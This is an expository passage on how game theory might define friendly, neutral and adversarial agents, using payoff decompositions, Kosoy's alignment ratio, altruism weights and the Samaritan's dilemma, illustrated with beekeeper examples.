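# Friendly, neutral and adversarial agents in game theory

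## What a game contains, and what the ordinary words ask for

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general formulation in 1944, and economists, social scientists and biologists have used it since. Its models contain players, the actions open to them, and numbers for how well each player does, but nothing labelled friendship or hostility. People often use such terms to describe agents, calling an ally friendly, a rival adversarial and a passer-by neutral. Researchers have proposed several exact but conflicting definitions of these words within the theory.

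In *Modeling Friends and Foes* (2018), Ortega and Legg of DeepMind asked how an agent could tell from raw data whether its environment (whatever determines its payoff besides its own action) is "a friend, a foe, or anything in between". The answer helps the agent decide whether to be predictable, because predictability lets a friend help it and a foe exploit it.

### The parts of a game

The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics defines a game as having players, each with a set of possible courses of action, and outcomes that depend on the combination of actions they choose. The players have preferences over those combinations, and each player knows these preferences and knows that the others know them too. A payoff is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for a player.

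A game differs from an ordinary decision in that somebody else is thinking too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a man who wants to kick a rock down a hill. He need only consider the rock's mass, the slope and the risk to his toes, since the rock will do nothing to help or thwart him. If he wants to kick another person down the hill, he must also consider that the person may see the kick coming and act first.

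In many games, payoffs show only the order of a player's preferences. A player prefers an outcome worth 3 to one worth 2, and writing 300 instead of 3 would express the same preference. When outcomes depend on chance, players have to average over them, so the distances between the numbers also matter. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to build a scale of that kind. Even on that scale, the zero is arbitrary. Adding 10 to all of one player's payoffs changes none of its choices, so the sign of a payoff does not by itself show whether the player has been harmed or helped.

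Early economists took utility, the quantity behind a payoff, to be a kind of inner satisfaction. Paul Samuelson redefined it in 1938, and many theorists now follow him in treating it as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently makes more probable. They like this definition because it lets them apply the theory to a bee or a firm as well as a person, but it also means that a table of payoffs doesn't describe anyone's motives.

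A player's best response is a strategy that gives them the highest possible payoff, given what the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police offer two suspected robbers the same deal. If both refuse to confess, each gets a payoff of 3. If both confess, each gets 2. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free with a payoff of 4 and the partner gets 0. Confessing is the best response to a partner who confesses (2 beats 0) and also to a partner who refuses (4 beats 3), so game theorists say that confessing strictly dominates refusing. Both suspects therefore confess and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had refused.

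Mutual confession is the Nash equilibrium of this game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Some games have more than one. Suppose two players get 10 each if both choose the first of two options, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Both choosing the first option and both choosing the second are equilibria, although it is hard to imagine sensible players aiming for the second.

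Other games have no equilibrium unless the players randomise. The encyclopedia describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while a hunter waits, out of sight, at one of them. If either player reasons their way to a particular bridge, the other can repeat the reasoning and respond to it, so the hunter can wait there or the fugitive can avoid it. The players can instead use mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over their actions. In the encyclopedia's version, falling rocks and cobras make two of the bridges more dangerous. If all three were equally safe, a fugitive who chose each with probability one third would escape two times in three wherever the hunter waited, and a hunter who chose the same way would catch him one time in three wherever he crossed.

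### Opposed, shared and mixed interests

Game theorists sort games by how the players' payoffs relate. In a zero-sum game the payoffs are opposite, as in tic-tac-toe, where a move that brings one player closer to winning brings the other closer to losing. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Game Theory Course*, point out that "constant-sum" would be a more proper name, because the contest is the same whether the two payoffs always add up to 0 or always add up to 1. In a common-payoff game the payoffs are identical, so what is best for one player is best for everybody. *Game Theory intro*, a set of lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, treats zero-sum games as pure competition and common-payoff games as pure coordination.

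A table for a two-player common-payoff or zero-sum game needs only one number per cell, because the other player's payoff is either the same number or its negative. The wider class of general-sum games allows any relation between the payoffs, and most games fit neither special case. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both suspects prefer joint silence to joint confession, but each would rather be the only one who confesses.

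Researchers who train several learning agents together use much the same division. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the field's algorithms, groups them by whether they are for fully cooperative, fully competitive or mixed settings. Each of these labels describes a whole game, but people usually call one particular agent friendly towards another, and the other may not be friendly in return. The labels are therefore not ready-made definitions of friend and foe.

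### Five tests

Ordinary usage suggests five tests for a formal account of attitude, meaning whether an agent is friendly, neutral or adversarial towards another, and how strongly. A single definition may not be able to pass them all.

The plainest test concerns *sign*. Friends help and adversaries harm, so the account should tell one direction from the other.

An account of friendliness and hostility should also give a *degree*, since people speak of lukewarm allies and bitter enemies. If it only sorted agents into friendly, neutral and adversarial, it would put a neighbour who holds a door in the same class as one who donates a kidney. But one can measure degree by how much good an agent does or by how much it would give up to do it, and the two measures may well rank a rich donor and a poor one in opposite orders.

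Calling an act help or harm requires a *neutral point* to measure from, and that point is hard to define. The rock on the hillside is clearly neutral. In everyday speech, so is a person minding her own business, but she adjusts her plans to what others do and may leave them much better or worse off as a side effect. One could measure help and harm from what a purely self-interested agent would have done in her place, from the other actions open to her, or from what she would have done without knowing anything about the person affected. The same act can count as help by one of these measures and as neutral by another.

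A story about soldiers awaiting an attack at the Battle of Delium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Plato, shows the difference between effect and motive. Each soldier can see that his own stand is unlikely to decide the battle, and that his comrades can see the same about theirs. An army of brave men could therefore reason its way into running before the enemy had moved. Every man who runs leaves the others more exposed, though none of them wishes the others ill. Calling the runaways hostile would fit the effect of their running but mistake their motive. It is just as easy to call a well-meaning helper friendly and overlook that he makes everything worse.

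*Ability* is the remaining test. A friend tied to a chair and a stranger who can't be bothered give equally little help, but few people would describe them in the same words. Ortega and Legg, however, describe both an agent that does not try to maximise the payoff and one that cannot, because its reasoning power is limited, as choosing in a way that is "indifferent" to where the reward lies. This is natural if the aim is to detect attitudes from raw data, because in such data the two agents behave alike.

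So the tests can conflict. A definition based only on effects makes it fairly easy to assign a sign but has trouble with motive. A definition based on motive, or on the difference between unable and unwilling, needs facts that an observer may have no way to collect. A payoff table doesn't contain those facts either, if one reads payoffs as Samuelson did. How much a failure matters probably depends on what the definition is for. Before he crosses a river, a fugitive needs to know what the hunter will do about his choice of bridge, but not whether she bears him a grudge or is just doing her job.

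### Three small games

Three examples are simple enough that any definition of attitude can be applied to them. In the two-box game, an agent picks one of two boxes and the environment puts a reward of 1 in one of them. The agent gets the reward if it picks the box that contains it, and nothing otherwise. The table gives only the agent's payoffs.

| | Reward in box 1 | Reward in box 2 |
|---|---|---|
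| Agent picks box 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent picks box 2 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent picks box 1 with probability *p* and the environment puts the reward there with probability *q*. The agent's expected payoff is then *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Suppose also that the environment knows *p* but not which box the agent will pick. If *p* is 0.9, a friendly environment puts the reward in box 1, for an expected payoff of 0.9, and a hostile one puts it in box 2, for an expected payoff of 0.1. If the agent always picks box 1, these payoffs become 1 and 0. If it tosses a fair coin, its expected payoff is one half for every value of *q*, so it doesn't matter whether the environment is friendly or hostile. To decide how predictable to be, the agent therefore needs some view of which kind of environment it is facing.

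The table doesn't include payoffs for the environment. Ortega and Legg's model doesn't have any either, and the environment there simply reacts to the agent's strategy. An ordinary two-player game needs payoffs for both players, so we have to add the environment's. If the environment also gets 1 for a match, we get the coordination game of Jackson and colleagues, in which both players do well if they choose the same side. It has three equilibria: both players choose box 1, both choose box 2, or both toss a coin. If the environment gets 1 for a mismatch instead, we get Matching Pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. Its only equilibrium is for both to toss a coin.

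The other two examples, Game A and Game B, differ only in how Column's choice affects Row's payoff. In both, Row chooses U or D and Column chooses L or R. Column gets 1 for R and 0 for L, whatever Row does. Row gets 1 for U and 0 for D. If Column chooses R, Row's payoff rises by 3 in Game A and falls by 3 in Game B. Each cell gives Row's payoff first.

| Game A | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 0 | 4, 1 |
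| D | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

| Game B | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 0 | −2, 1 |
| D | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |

A story may help to keep the two games apart. Column earns a little money by keeping bees, and R means putting the hives by the fence. In Game A, Row is a neighbour whose orchard the bees pollinate. In Game B, Row runs a café next door, and the bees bother customers on its terrace.

Both games are general-sum. Row gets 1 more from U than from D in either column, so U strictly dominates D. Column gets 1 more from R than from L in either row, so R strictly dominates L. The only Nash equilibrium of each game is therefore (U, R). This equilibrium gives Row 4 in Game A and minus 2 in Game B. If Column played L instead, Row would get 1 in both games.

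Column plays R and gets a payoff of 1 in both games, and Row's payoff doesn't affect Column's in either. Judged by effect and compared with L, Column does Row a favour worth 3 in Game A and an injury of 3 in Game B. If the neutral point is instead a coin toss between L and R, the favour and the injury both shrink to 1.5. If it is a Column that considers only its own payoff, both are zero, because Column already chooses that way.

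## Why payoffs and equilibria do not say who is friendly

Column makes the same choice for the same payoff in Games A and B, but Row does far better in Game A. We therefore can't tell from Column's own payoffs whether Row should be glad of Column's presence. There is one class of games where we can tell, and much of the appeal of the word "adversary" in game theory probably comes from those games.

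### Where "adversary" is exact

In a two-player zero-sum game, Column's best response to any fixed strategy of Row's maximizes Column's payoff and so minimizes Row's. The best responses are the same whether Column hates Row or only wants to win, so Row doesn't need to find out which.

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, adds something less obvious. Suppose Row prepares for the worst and assumes that Column will learn Row's mixed strategy *p* before choosing a strategy *q*. Row then picks the *p* whose worst case is least bad. Now suppose that Column has to commit itself to *q* and Row gets to react. Reacting can't leave Row worse off than being found out, and one would expect it to be better. The theorem states that in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions the two amounts are equal:

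max over *p* of min over *q* of *u*(*p*, *q*) = min over *q* of max over *p* of *u*(*p*, *q*)

Here *u* is Row's expected payoff, and theorists call the common amount the value of the game. In *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018) count this value and the minimax strategies that guarantee it among the main tools for analysing such games.

If the agent in the two-box game picks box 1 with probability *p*, a hostile environment can hold its expected payoff to the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. The agent does best by tossing a coin, which guarantees it one half. If the environment instead commits to a probability *q*, the agent can get the larger of *q* and 1 − *q*, and the environment can keep that down to one half by tossing a coin too. An agent that assumes the worst loses nothing against a competent opponent, which would have held it to one half anyway.

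Outside zero-sum games, the same caution can lower a player's payoff. In the earlier game, two players get 10 each for agreeing on the first option and 1 each for agreeing on the second. A player who treats her partner as an enemy should choose the first option only one time in eleven, since this guarantees her an average of 10/11 whatever he does. But a partner who cares only about his own payoff would have joined her on the first option, and each would have received 10.

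Real conflicts are often not zero-sum either. In *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) repeat a warning that researchers have modelled attacks on machine-learning systems as zero-sum games, although the attacker's gain may differ from the learner's loss. A spammer, for example, wants sales, so he gains nothing if the filter also blocks a message from your dentist, but you lose the message. Chen and colleagues also mention sellers of the same goods, who compete for buyers but together bring more buyers to the market. With three players, even a zero-sum game doesn't make everybody enemies, because two may gain together at the expense of the third.

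### The same incentives with different victims

Take any two-player game and add to Row's payoff a number *f*(*c*) that depends only on Column's action *c*. When Row compares two of its own actions, *r* and *r′*, the added number cancels:

[*u*(*r*, *c*) + *f*(*c*)] − [*u*(*r′*, *c*) + *f*(*c*)] = *u*(*r*, *c*) − *u*(*r′*, *c*)

The term *f* also cancels if Column randomises, since its average is the same whatever Row does. Row's best responses stay the same, and so do Column's, because Column's payoffs have not changed. The game therefore keeps all its Nash equilibria. But *f* can be any function of Column's action, so that action can raise or lower Row's payoff by any amount.

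This construction gives Game A when *f*(L) = 0 and *f*(R) = 3, and Game B when *f*(L) = 0 and *f*(R) = −3.

We can also add to Column's payoff a number that depends only on Row's action. This gives the two further games below, which have exactly the same best responses as Games A and B.

| Identical payoffs | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| D | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Opposite payoffs | L | R |
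|---|---|---|
| U | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

U and R are still dominant in both games, so a perfect team and a pair of zero-sum opponents would leave the same record of play. Hwang and Rey-Bellet study games that share their incentives with both a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game. These include a standard economic model in which three or more firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

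This is a problem for anyone who follows Samuelson and treats payoffs as a summary of behaviour, because an observer can never infer *f* from Row's choices between U and D. To learn that the bees are a nuisance, the observer would have to watch the café owner make a choice outside the game, such as whether to pay the beekeeper to move the hives.

### The part that equilibrium ignores

In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) proved that every game with finitely many players and actions can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a potential part, a harmonic part and a nonstrategic part.

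The nonstrategic part of a player's payoff is the average over that player's own actions, with the others' actions held fixed. The player's own choice does not affect this average. In Game A, Row's average is 0.5 if Column plays L and 3.5 if Column plays R. In Game B, the averages are 0.5 and minus 2.5. Subtracting these averages from Row's payoffs leaves 0.5 for U and minus 0.5 for D in both games.

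The remainder holds all the incentives, and it splits into a potential part and a harmonic part. Each outcome can be represented as a point, with an arrow between any two outcomes that differ in one player's action, showing how much that player gains by switching. In a potential game, each outcome can be given a height so that a player's gain from any switch equals the rise in height. The highest outcome is an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In a harmonic game, the arrows run in circles. In Matching Pennies, for example, one player switches to get a match, the other switches to break it, and the cycle repeats. Harmonic games almost never have an equilibrium without randomising, but they always have one in which every player chooses each action with equal probability. In any other game, the arrows are the sum of a potential game's arrows and a harmonic game's arrows.

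Candogan and colleagues describe the potential part as the interactions one could represent as a common interest, and the harmonic part as the conflict between the players. The two versions of the two-box game fit this description. Apart from a constant, the coordination version has only a potential part, and Matching Pennies has only a harmonic part.

Games A and B fit less well. They have the same potential part and no harmonic part, so bees that pollinate differ from bees that pester only in the nonstrategic part. It would also be odd to read the potential part as a shared purpose, since Row just likes U and Column just likes R. Hwang and Rey-Bellet's finer split seems more accurate here. It has separate components for common interest, opposed interest and incentives that don't depend on what the other player does, and the first two are zero in Games A and B.

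The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a potential game, which is more surprising. A suspect gains 1 by confessing if the partner refuses and 2 if the partner confesses. The table splits one suspect's payoffs.

| | Part with the incentives | Nonstrategic part | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | −0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Only this suspect confesses | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Only the partner confesses | −1 | 1 | 0 |
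| Both confess | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Judged by the incentives alone, mutual confession is the best outcome for both suspects, so there is no dilemma. The dilemma comes from the nonstrategic part, where one suspect's confession lowers the other's payoff by 2.5. Candogan and colleagues found that this part does not affect which outcomes are equilibria but greatly affects how good they are for the players. Changing it can even make the equilibria coincide with the efficient outcomes, those in which no player could do better without another doing worse.

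Equilibrium does reflect some harms. In Matching Pennies, the environment hurts the agent in a way that depends on the agent's own choice, which is why the agent randomises in equilibrium. But an effect that a player can't change by acting differently has no influence on the equilibrium. For example, the bees lower the café's payoff by 3 whether or not it opens its terrace.

### Common and opposed payoffs

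In *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai split a two-player game into a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game, without first removing the nonstrategic part. If Row gets *a* and Column gets *b* in a cell of the payoff table, the common-payoff game gives each of them (*a* + *b*)/2, and the zero-sum game gives Row (*a* − *b*)/2 and Column (*b* − *a*)/2. These add up to the original payoffs, and every two-player game has exactly one such split.

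From it they build the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive. Find the largest payoff in the common part, then find the minimax value of the opposed part. Row gets the sum of the two numbers and Column gets the first minus the second. A short account under nearly the same title, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), has this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
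| Bottom | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Row does better with Bottom in either column, and Column then prefers Right, so the equilibrium gives Row 300 and Column 100. The common part is largest at Bottom Left, where it gives each player 340. In the opposed part, Row gets 40 or 20 from Top and 260 or 100 from Bottom, so Row plays Bottom and Column holds Row to 100, which is the value of this part. Adding 100 to Row's 340 and subtracting it from Column's gives a coco value of 440 for Row and 240 for Column. To reach it, they choose Bottom Left, where Row gets 600 and gives Column 160 of it. Each then has 140 more than in equilibrium, but only because Row can make this payment. Rong and Halpern (2018) point out in *Cooperative Equilibrium* that players who can't make side payments can't always achieve the coco value.

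A game's common and opposed parts seem well suited to measuring friendship and hostility. In Game B the common part is largest at (U, L), where it is 0.5, and the opposed part has a value of minus 1.5. The coco value is therefore minus 1 for Row and 2 for Column, which they reach if the café owner pays the beekeeper 2 to keep the hives away from the fence. Unlike the equilibrium, the coco value reflects the bees' effect on the café.

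In Game A, however, the value is 3 for Row and 2 for Column. The orchard owner has to pay 1 for pollination that the beekeeper would have provided for nothing, because Column could threaten to play L, which would lower Column's payoff by 1 and Row's by 3, and the opposed part counts this threat in Column's favor. That makes sense in a theory of bargaining, and Kalai and Kalai show that the major solutions to the bargaining problem, by John Nash, John Harsanyi and others, all agree for games of this kind. But the value measures what the players could extract from each other, and the beekeeper in the story does not intend to extract anything.

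There is also a problem with units. Multiply Column's payoffs in Game B by 10, so that R is worth 10 to Column and L still nothing. Column's preferences are the same as before, but the split is not:

| Game B, common part | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U, original payoffs | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| U, Column's payoffs times 10 | 0.5 | 4 |

The best joint outcome has moved from L to R. The opposed part now has a value of minus 6, and the coco value becomes minus 2 and 10, which is what the players get in equilibrium. If the payoffs are sums of money, this is right, because nobody should move hives that earn 10 to save a café 3. If each player's payoffs are on a private scale, the choice of scale is arbitrary, and so is any conclusion about how much the players have in common. Kalai and Kalai avoid this problem by assuming transferable utility, meaning one player can transfer payoff to the other unit for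 unit.

Even the label "zero-sum" depends on the units used for each player's payoffs. If one player's payoffs in a zero-sum game are doubled, the sum is no longer always zero, although no player's preferences have changed. Chen and colleagues therefore treat two games as equivalent if they differ only in the scale of each player's payoffs and in nonstrategic terms, and they show that neither difference affects best responses.

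### Turner's question and Kosoy's ratio

People commonly regard players' incentives as completely opposed in constant-sum games and completely aligned in common-payoff games. For games in between, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner posed the open question of what one needs, besides the payoff table, to compute how aligned one player is with the other. He allowed the answer to differ between the two players, since in the prisoner's dilemma one suspect may stay loyal to a partner who confesses. He thought the measure would have to depend on the players' strategies as well as the table, and he wanted it to stay the same after rescaling either player's payoffs or adding a constant to them.

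The Kalai and Kalai split fails the condition about rescaling. Correlation between the two players' payoffs meets it, and equals plus 1 in common-payoff games and minus 1 in zero-sum games, except when payoffs never vary. Over the four cells, it is about 0.95 in Game A and minus 0.95 in Game B. But correlation is the same in both directions, so it would class the café owner as an enemy of the beekeeper even though nothing that happens at the café affects the beekeeper's income.

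Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on AI alignment, proposed a ratio that Turner accepted as a solution. Fix the strategies that both players are using. Column's alignment with Row is then

(*u* − *u*min) / (*u*max − *u*min)

where *u* is Row's expected payoff, and *u*min and *u*max are the lowest and highest expected payoffs that Column could have given Row by changing only its own strategy. The ratio is 1 if Column did the best it could for Row, and 0 if it did the worst.

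At (U, R) in Game A, Row gets 4 and would have got 1 if Column had played L, so the ratio is (4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 1. In Game B, Row gets −2 and would have got 1, so the ratio is 0. The beekeeper therefore goes from perfectly aligned to perfectly unaligned when an orchard owner sells to a café owner, even though the beekeeper's behaviour and attitudes stay the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a suspect who confesses always scores 0, like the opponent in a zero-sum game, even if he regrets confessing.

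Column's payoffs don't appear in the formula, but Kosoy noted that one can include them by assuming that Column plays a best response. Column then scores 0 in any zero-sum game and 1 in any common-payoff game, as Turner wanted for the two ends of his scale, provided that its choice affects Row's payoff. Without that assumption, a father who lets his daughter win at tic-tac-toe can score 1 even though the game is zero-sum. I think this counts in the ratio's favour, because he isn't acting as her adversary.

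If Column can't affect Row's payoff, the ratio is 0 divided by 0. One could set it to 1, because Column did as well by Row as it could, but 0 would be just as reasonable, so it is better to leave it undefined. The friend tied to a chair then gets no score, which is reasonable. But the environment in the equilibrium of Matching Pennies gets no score either, because an agent that tosses a coin gets one half whatever the environment does. This is a problem because that environment is the standard example of an adversary, and the ratio can't classify it when both sides play well. Kosoy's remedy was to let the other player choose after seeing the first player's strategy. Against an agent that favours one box even slightly, a hostile environment then scores 0 and a friendly one scores 1. The ratio is still undefined only when the agent chooses each box with equal probability.

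I find the ratio's dependence on the list of options more troubling. Suppose that the beekeeper in Game B could also burn the café down, which would leave Row with minus 9. Putting the hives by the fence now scores (−2 + 9)/(1 + 9), or 0.7, and he looks fairly friendly merely because he isn't an arsonist. In Game A, suppose that he could sell his house and give the orchard owner the money, for a payoff of 31. His score for the same hives drops from 1 to 0.1. One could leave out options that no sane person would consider, but then one needs a rule for deciding which they are. (Matthew Rabin's kindness function, which economists use to judge intentions, also compares an act with its alternatives.)

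Another objection is that the ratio measures a choice, while "aligned" and "friendly" describe agents. A friend tends to help across a wide range of situations, and one helpful act doesn't show that. One could reply that the "game" may be everything an agent ever does, with its whole way of behaving as a single strategy. The ratio would then measure how well the agent's behaviour as a whole serves you. That is the right thing to want, but the formula adds little to saying so in words.

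### Judging by effect

The defence of Kosoy's ratio is that it measures how one player's actual choices affect the other's payoff, which is what Turner wanted to measure. An orchard owner deciding how many trees to plant needs to know where the hives will be, but she doesn't need to know whether the beekeeper likes her.

Robotics has similar definitions. Yang and Parasuraman (2023), in *A Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Decision-Making for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, consider teams of robots that explore dangerous places. Each robot has needs, ranging from safety and energy up to teamwork and learning. Another agent is an adversary if its appearance raises the robot's needs, friendly if it lowers them, and neutral if it leaves them unchanged. By this definition, even a rock is an adversary if it lies in a robot's path, because the robot spends energy getting around it.

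This definition is sensible up to a point for a robot with a limited battery. But Yang and Parasuraman separate "intentional" adversaries, which set out to do damage, from unintentional ones such as obstacles, and their formula doesn't distinguish between them. They also model two groups that are adversaries to each other as players in a zero-sum game, which doesn't follow from the definition. Two factories that pollute each other's water are adversaries under the definition because each raises the other's needs, but their game isn't zero-sum, since both would gain from agreeing to stop.

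Their neutral point is the other agent's absence. Suppose Row gets 1 without a beekeeper, the same as when the beekeeper plays L. Then the beekeeper is friendly in Game A and adversarial in Game B, which agrees with Kosoy's ratio. Other neutral points give different classifications. Rong and Halpern, who want to explain why people cooperate, compare a player's payoff with the most she could get if her partner always played a best response. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, that maximum is 1 and mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so cooperation leaves her 2 better off. In Games A and B, the maximum is 4 and −2 respectively, which is what Row gets, so by this measure the beekeeper neither helps nor harms Row in either game.

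That verdict is the better guide if the café owner wants to change the beekeeper's behaviour. Suppose she offers him 1.5 to keep his hives away from the fence. If he cares only about his income, he will accept, since the hives by the fence earn him 1. If he enjoys watching her customers flee, he may well refuse. He scores 0 on Kosoy's ratio in both cases, because his behaviour was the same until she made the offer.

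## Writing care and spite into the payoffs

If a beekeeper turns down 1.5 to move hives that earn him 1, a standard game theorist would say that the payoff table is wrong. Payoffs should cover everything a player cares about, so if the beekeeper enjoys watching the café's customers flee, his payoffs should include that enjoyment. A friend is then a player whose payoff rises with yours, an enemy is one whose payoff falls as yours rises, and the theory needs no further concept. Jamison (2011) remarks that game theorists tend to simply assume they have the full and correct payoffs.

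### A price on other people's payoffs

As it stands, this answer proves too much. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash, so their payoffs rise and fall together, although neither may care about the other at all. To tell care from shared interest, one has to keep two sets of numbers. One holds what each player gets for himself, such as money or minutes saved, which economists call his material payoff. The other holds what he makes of it once he has taken other people into account. The simplest link between them is a weighted sum:

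*U*₁ = *u*₁ + λ*u*₂

Here *u*₁ is the player's own material payoff, *u*₂ is the other player's, and λ is the altruism weight. A player with a λ of 0.2 would give up as much as 0.2 of his own payoff to raise the other player's by 1. If λ is zero, he considers only his own payoff, and if it is negative, he would give up some of his own payoff to lower the other player's.

Francis Edgeworth wrote this formula down in 1881, in a study of how two people bargain. He called the weight a coefficient of effective sympathy, and he thought most people value a neighbour's happiness at some fraction of their own, a fraction that shrinks with social distance. He argued that as both people's weights grow, the range of bargains they might strike narrows towards the one with the greatest total happiness.

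If two people, Ann and Ben, value each other's happiness, each is partly pleased by the other's pleasure. Let *U*₁ = *u*₁ + *s*₁*U*₂ and *U*₂ = *u*₂ + *s*₂*U*₁. Substituting the second equation into the first gives (1 − *s*₁*s*₂)*U*₁ = *u*₁ + *s*₁*u*₂. As long as *s*₁*s*₂ is below 1, Ann makes the same choices as she would if she simply put a weight of *s*₁ on Ben's own payoff, *u*₂.

If the beekeeper takes the café owner's 1.5, he ends up with 1.5 and she ends up with minus 0.5. If he refuses, he ends up with 1 and she ends up with minus 2. Under the formula, he therefore refuses only if the altruism weight λ is below minus 1/3. Unlike Kosoy's ratio, λ separates a spiteful beekeeper from one who only wants the income, and it gives a sign, a degree and a neutral point at zero. The degree measures how much a player would give up to help or harm the other, but the player's ability to help or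 harm has to be measured separately.

### How much care it takes

Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs that researchers often use: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector whose partner gets 0. With care included, one player's payoffs become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3λ | 5λ |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + λ |

Against a partner who defects, cooperating is better when 5λ exceeds 1 + λ, or when λ is above 1/4. Against a partner who cooperates, it is better when 3 + 3λ exceeds 5, or when λ is above 2/3. Defection is therefore dominant when λ is below 1/4, and cooperation is dominant when λ is above 2/3. Between those values, the best reply is to do the opposite of what the partner does.

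In that middle range, two players who care about each other equally can settle into a surprisingly unequal arrangement. Suppose both have a λ of 1/2, which is a good deal of concern for a stranger. There are two equilibria without randomising, and in each of them one player cooperates and gets nothing while the other defects and gets 5. The cooperator would not switch, because defecting would raise her own payoff by 1 but lower her partner's by 4.

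In the earlier version of the game, where the robbers got 4, 3, 2 and 0, the order of the thresholds is reversed. Keeping silent is the best reply to a silent partner when λ is above 1/3, but to a confessing partner only when λ is above 1. Between those values the best reply is to copy the partner, so mutual silence and mutual confession are both equilibria. With a λ of 1/2, these robbers therefore keep silent only if they trust each other to do so, whereas in the other Prisoner's Dilemma one keeps silent while the other confesses.

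Suppose Row plays U in Games A and B. By moving from L to R, Column gains 1 and changes Row's payoff by 3, upwards in Game A and downwards in Game B. Column therefore plays R in Game A if 1 + 3λ is positive, which means λ is above −1/3, and in Game B if 1 − 3λ is positive, which means λ is below 1/3. When λ is between these two values, Column plays R in both games, as a neutral player would. A beekeeper with a λ of −0.2 still pollinates the orchard of a neighbour he dislikes. With a λ of 0.2, he still drives away the customers of a café owner he is fond of, because the honey is worth 1 to him and he would give up only 0.6 to spare her a loss of 3.

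These thresholds depend on the units in which payoffs are measured. If Column's payoffs in Game B are multiplied by ten, he keeps the hives by the fence for any λ below 10/3. Levine (1998) acknowledges in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* that such a weight is meaningful only when both players' payoffs are on a common scale. Money provides that scale, at least for small sums. Without a common scale, λ has the same scaling problem as the split into common and opposed payoffs.

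### Care that does harm and spite that helps

Weak care often fails to help. Strong care can also leave everybody worse off than indifference would, contrary to what Edgeworth's narrowing range of bargains might suggest.

The best-known case comes from James Buchanan's 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, reprinted in the Independent Review in 2025. Suppose that a man can work, which leaves him with 2 after subtracting the effort, or stay idle and have nothing. If he is idle, a Samaritan can give up 2 to provide help worth 3 to him. She helps if 3λ is more than 2, so if λ is above 2/3. If the man knows this, he stays idle and gets 3, whereas with a neighbour who cared less he would have worked and got 2. Their combined material payoff falls from 2 to 1. The Samaritan loses even when her pleasure in his comfort is counted. With a λ of 0.8, she ends up with 0.4, but she would have had 1.6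 if he had worked.

Her trouble comes from the timing as much as from her kindness. If she could bind herself to refuse before he chose, he would work. In the rotten kid theorem, by contrast, a selfish child behaves well because a generous parent hands out the money afterwards. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, worked out when each result applies. An altruist who moves last can get her best outcome if and only if the selfish person can't change how much she must give up to make him better off. The idle man can change this, by making himself so needy that he gains 3 when she gives up 2.

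Buchanan assumed nothing about why the Samaritan helps. *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds altruism to his model and finds that altruism alone does not account for the dilemma. The model must also include how much the Samaritan dislikes helping someone who gives nothing back. So the dilemma is weaker evidence against friendly motives than its name suggests, and a Samaritan who helped out of habit or duty would be just as easy to exploit.

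*Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) describes two more ways altruism can do harm. An altruist who expects to be soft later may do something wasteful now to protect herself. A mother might, for example, spend her savings early so that her son can't count on them. Altruists also find it hard to enforce agreements, because they hate to punish. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, selfish players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever after a betrayal. The threat is believable because defection is their best reply to defection. It isn't the best reply for players with a λ between 1/4 and 2/3, so they would need a more elaborate threat. Alger and Weibull (2009), in *Kinship, Incentives and Evolution*, also found that the effort of two equally altruistic siblings does not move in one direction as their altruism grows.

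Altruism can also leave people worse off when nobody takes advantage of it, as in this traffic example. Ann can drive to work on North Road, or on South Road and then a lane. Ben can take South Road, or North Road and then a different lane. A road takes 10 minutes with one car on it and 20 with two, and each lane takes 15. If both use only roads, each arrives in 10 minutes. Suppose instead that both usually take the routes with lanes, which take 25 minutes each. If Ann switches to North Road, her trip falls to 20 minutes and Ben's rises to 35. A selfish Ann switches to save 5 minutes, Ben then moves to the empty South Road, and both arrive in 10. If Ann's λ is above 1/2, she stays on her usual route because switching would save her 5 minutes but add 10 to Ben's trip. If Ben's λ is also above 1/2, he stays too, and together they waste half an hour each morning.

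This is a congestion game, in which players share resources that become slower or dearer as more of them use them. To judge such games, researchers compare the total cost in the worst equilibrium with the lowest possible total, and call the ratio the price of anarchy. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, found its largest possible value when costs rise linearly and all players are equally altruistic. In the notation of Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, it is

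(5 + 4α) / (2 + α)

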